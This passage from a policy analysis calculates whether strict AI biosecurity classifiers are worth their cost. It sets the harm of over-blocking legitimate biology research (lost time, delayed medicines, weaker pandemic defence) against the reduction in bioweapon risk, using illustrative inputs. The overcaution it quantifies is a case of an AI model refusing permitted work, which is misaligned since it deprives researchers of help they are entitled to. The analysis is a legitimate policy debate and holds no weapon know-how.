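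A state programme can get round limits on information and materials, so RAND would rely more on convincing it that an attack would fail or be traced to it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that public health preparation is therefore a form of deterrence, because an attack achieves less against a population that can respond quickly.

If the other layers worked well, a strict classifier would have less left to do. Let *L* be the share of attacks that the other layers would stop anyway, out of those that a strict setting would have stopped. The strict setting's contribution then shrinks to:

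*remaining contribution* = *contribution alone* × (1 − *L*)

The 2025 forecast implies that its precautions would remove about 89% of the risk added by AI. If they could do this with a narrow classifier, *L* would be about 0.89, and a strict setting would prevent roughly a tenth as many attacks as it would without them.

The true value of *L* is probably much lower at present. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, safeguards on frontier models are mostly voluntary, DNA screening isn't mandatory across the whole private market, and outbreak detection remains too reactive. Strict thresholds are therefore worth more now than they will be if governments build the other layers. This supports treating a strict setting as temporary and reviewing it when screening takes full effect in October 2027.

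Layers can also support one another. In a RAND (2026) podcast, Guerra, who led the strategy, lists help with bypassing biosecurity controls as one of three main dangers of AI in biology. A classifier that blocks such help makes DNA screening more effective. But requests for help evading screening are plainly dangerous, so a narrow classifier should already block them.

Strict classifiers may hurt monitoring more than they help it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains RAND's idea that an attacker who tries several models and several suppliers leaves traces that look harmless separately but suspicious together. A strict classifier adds many false alarms to those traces and may send users to models that nobody monitors. In an interview with RAND, Guerra favored "managed access and not blanket prohibitions".

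### A break-even calculation

The forecasts can help answer the narrower question of how much a strict setting would have to reduce the risk to break even. The calculation below compares a strict setting with a lenient one over a year. The size of the event and the risk added by AI come from the 2025 study. Every other input is an illustrative guess with no source.

Suppose people send a model 100 million legitimate biology requests a year. The strict setting blocks an extra 5% of them, and each block costs the user $10 in lost time:

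*cost* = 100,000,000 × 0.05 × $10 = $50 million

On the other side is an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the smallest that counts in the forecast. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, then:

*harm* = 100,000 × $10 million = $1 trillion

The break-even point is the cost divided by the harm. The strict setting is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of such an epidemic by at least 5 in 100,000.

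To estimate the actual reduction, start with the 1.2 percentage points between the baseline of 0.3% and the 1.5% forecast for highly capable AI. Only part of that added risk is within the classifier's reach. Suppose that a tenth of it involves this particular model, that a fifth of those attacks need borderline content, that the strict setting blocks an extra 30% of those, and that the attackers have no substitute in 30% of the blocked cases:

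*reduction* = 0.012 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.00002

The result is about 2 in 100,000, less than half of what the strict setting needs to break even. The strict setting prevents about two expected deaths a year, worth about $22 million, and costs $50 million. Each dollar spent returns about 43 cents in benefit. If the epidemic were ten times as deadly, each dollar would return $4.32, and the strict setting would be well worth its cost.

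### Which inputs decide the answer

Because the calculation only multiplies and divides, doubling any input on the benefit side has the same effect as doubling any other. The inputs differ in how uncertain they are. The next table changes one input at a time, using ranges that are also illustrative.

| Input | Value used | Needed to break even | Range tried | Benefit per $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
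| Legitimate requests a year | 100 million | 43 million | 10 million to 1 billion | $4.32 to $0.04 |
| Extra requests blocked | 5% | 2.2% | 1% to 20% | $2.16 to $0.11 |
| Loss per block | $10 | $4.32 | $1 to $100 | $4.32 to $0.04 |
| Deaths in the epidemic | 100,000 | 231,000 | 100,000 to 10 million | $0.43 to $43.20 |
| Value of preventing a death | $10 million | $23 million | $5 million to $15 million | $0.22 to $0.65 |
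| Risk added by AI, in percentage points | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.1 to 5 | $0.04 to $1.80 |
| Share involving this model | 10% | 23% | 2% to 50% | $0.09 to $2.16 |
| Share needing borderline content | 20% | 46% | 5% to 80% | $0.11 to $1.73 |
| Extra share blocked | 30% | 69% | 10% to 60% | $0.14 to $0.86 |
| Share with no substitute | 30% | 69% | 1% to 100% | $0.01 to $1.44 |

Only two inputs, the value of preventing a death and the extra share blocked, leave the answer unchanged across their whole range. Changing the number of deaths could most easily reverse it. The figure of 100,000 is almost certainly too low here because it is the minimum size of the event, not a typical one, but the 1.2 points may be too high. Parry and colleagues' forecasters would add 0.4 points after a trial showing a fivefold advantage for chatbot users, and using that figure instead lowers the benefit to 14 cents per dollar.

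A separate risk model gives a more favourable result. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the danger from individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus. The model multiplies the number of people with relevant training by the shares who could make a virus, would try and would avoid being stopped, and by the chance that the attack becomes an epidemic. Righetti puts the yearly risk at 0.15% today. It would rise to about 1% if AI allowed an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and gave competent help with planning an attack. This increase would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, a loss of roughly $100 billion. These figures imply a value of about $8 million per death, close to the $10 million used here.

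If the classifier again affected 0.18% (the product of the last four factors) of the added harm, it would prevent losses of about $180 million a year and easily cover its cost. The 11 experts and superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's work gave a median estimate half as large, and the strict setting would still cover its cost. Righetti's estimate differs from the 2025 forecast mainly because Righetti expects about 2.5 million deaths if an attack takes off, 25 times the forecast's minimum. But Righetti's estimate assumes abilities that no published trial has yet found, and it covers only lone attackers, while Anthropic's strict setting is mainly a response to well-resourced groups.

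Changing one input at a time can also mislead, because some inputs move together. If open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, attackers can often use them instead, which lowers the benefit of strict thresholds. Scientists can switch to them too, which lowers the loss from each blocked request. If the benefit and the loss both fall by half, the ratio of benefit to cost stays at 43 cents per dollar. The availability of good substitutes is therefore a weaker argument against strictness than it first seems, unless scientists are less willing or able than attackers to switch.

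The result also depends on how strict the setting is. Fable 5's launch setting blocked far more than an extra 5% of biology requests. If it blocked an extra 90% of both legitimate requests and attacks that need borderline content, the cost would be $900 million and the benefit about $65 million, or 7 cents of benefit per dollar of cost.

A developer can improve the balance by reducing the cost, for example by exempting vetted users from the strict setting. Suppose, as in the earlier example of verified access, that these users send 80% of the requests the setting would block and account for 10% of the danger. Exempting them lowers the cost from $50 million to $10 million and the benefit from about $22 million to $19 million. The strict setting cost more than it returned when it applied to everyone, but with the exemption it returns almost $2 for every dollar of cost.

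### Epidemics far larger than the forecast

Epidemic death tolls have a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that they vary enormously and the rarest, largest epidemics can account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the epidemics in question would kill 100,000 people, 9% would kill a million and 1% would kill ten million. The typical epidemic would kill 100,000 people, but the average would be 280,000, which is above the 231,000 needed to break even. The worst 1% would account for more than a third of the expected deaths.

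RAND's strategy focuses on events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic. Guerra puts COVID-19's confirmed deaths at about seven million, so these events would kill 70 million people or more. At $10 million per death, the loss would be $700 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. A strict setting that cost $50 million would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly risk of such an event by one in 14 million.

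This reasoning makes strictness too easy to justify. It would let a developer block every biology request in the example, at a cost of $1 billion a year, if that cut the risk by about one in 700,000. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, and the 2025 forecast doesn't help because it covers all epidemics above 100,000 deaths, most of which would be far smaller than a huge pandemic. A slight delay to a vaccine could add enough deaths in a huge pandemic to cancel such a tiny gain. Large harms are a good reason to give more weight to the worst cases, but they make wrongly blocking requests more serious as well as wrongly allowing them.

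### Delayed medicines and weaker defences

The $10 loss per block covers a user's wasted time but not anything the research would have achieved, which could easily be the largest loss.

Under the central estimate, the strict setting prevents about two expected deaths a year. A medicine that saves 1,000 lives a year saves nearly three a day, so delaying one such medicine by one day would cancel the strict setting's benefit for the year. If the epidemic's assumed death toll were 2.5 million instead of 100,000, the strict setting would prevent about 54 expected deaths a year, and a 20-day delay would cancel that benefit.

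There is no published evidence that a classifier has delayed a medicine. Clinical trials take up much of a drug's development time, and a scientist who loses an afternoon to a blocked request may still start the trial on the planned date. Blocked users often get an answer from a fallback model, and some can apply for verified access. Most projects also fail, so many delays cause no deaths. But in this example, delaying one successful drug by one day is enough to reach the break-even point, so such delays don't have to be common.

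In an August statement quoted by Axios, Anthropic said that increasingly autonomous models would "undoubtedly speed the development of human therapies", but warned that the same abilities could help someone develop a weapon. If the models are useful enough to make attackers much more dangerous, withholding them from drug developers probably does substantial harm too.

Strict settings could also weaken the defence against epidemics. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that the most important protection is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Researchers in these fields often ask about dangerous viruses, so they are among those a strict classifier blocks most.

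Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pandemic that would kill a million people has a 2% chance of starting in any year. If blocked research weakened the response enough to raise deaths by 0.1%, the expected loss would be 20 lives a year, about ten times the number the strict setting saves in the central estimate. Verified access would reduce this loss for researchers who qualify. It would help less at a small public health laboratory in a country the programmes don't cover, although such a laboratory might be the first to see an outbreak.

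### Is the precision false?

Multiplying five guesses can produce an estimate that seems more reliable than it is. Suppose each of the five factors in the estimated reduction could plausibly be three times too high or too low, independently of the others. Under a standard statistical model of such errors, the product could be about 12 times too high or too low. The strict setting might then reduce the risk by anything from 0.2 to 25 in 100,000, with about a one in four chance that the true reduction exceeds the 5 in 100,000 needed to break even.

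The average reduction would also be higher than the central estimate, because a guess that is three times too low understates the benefit by more than a guess that is three times too high overstates it. Under the same assumptions, the average reduction is about 4.7 in 100,000, almost exactly the break-even point. So the calculation can't show that the strict setting fails, even if the number of deaths is left unchanged.

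Righetti reviews a long dispute over whether such methods suit terrorism. Attacks are too rare to provide good statistics, and specialists using similar models have reached opposite conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with advanced AI is 0.15% to 13% a year. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the danger of biological catastrophes, has the same difficulty. It relies on forecasts from a tournament of 170 superforecasters and subject experts and calls them probably the best that exist, while acknowledging that the two groups disagreed substantially.

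Even without doing the calculation, a company that chooses a strict setting at a cost of $50 million a year is acting as if the protection were worth at least that much. Writing down the inputs lets others challenge each one, and some are measurable. Anthropic could count the legitimate requests that each setting blocks, survey users about what the blocks cost them, and use expert teams to test how many disguised projects only the strict setting stops. It can't measure how often someone will attempt an attack or how many people would die, and the number of deaths affects the answer most.
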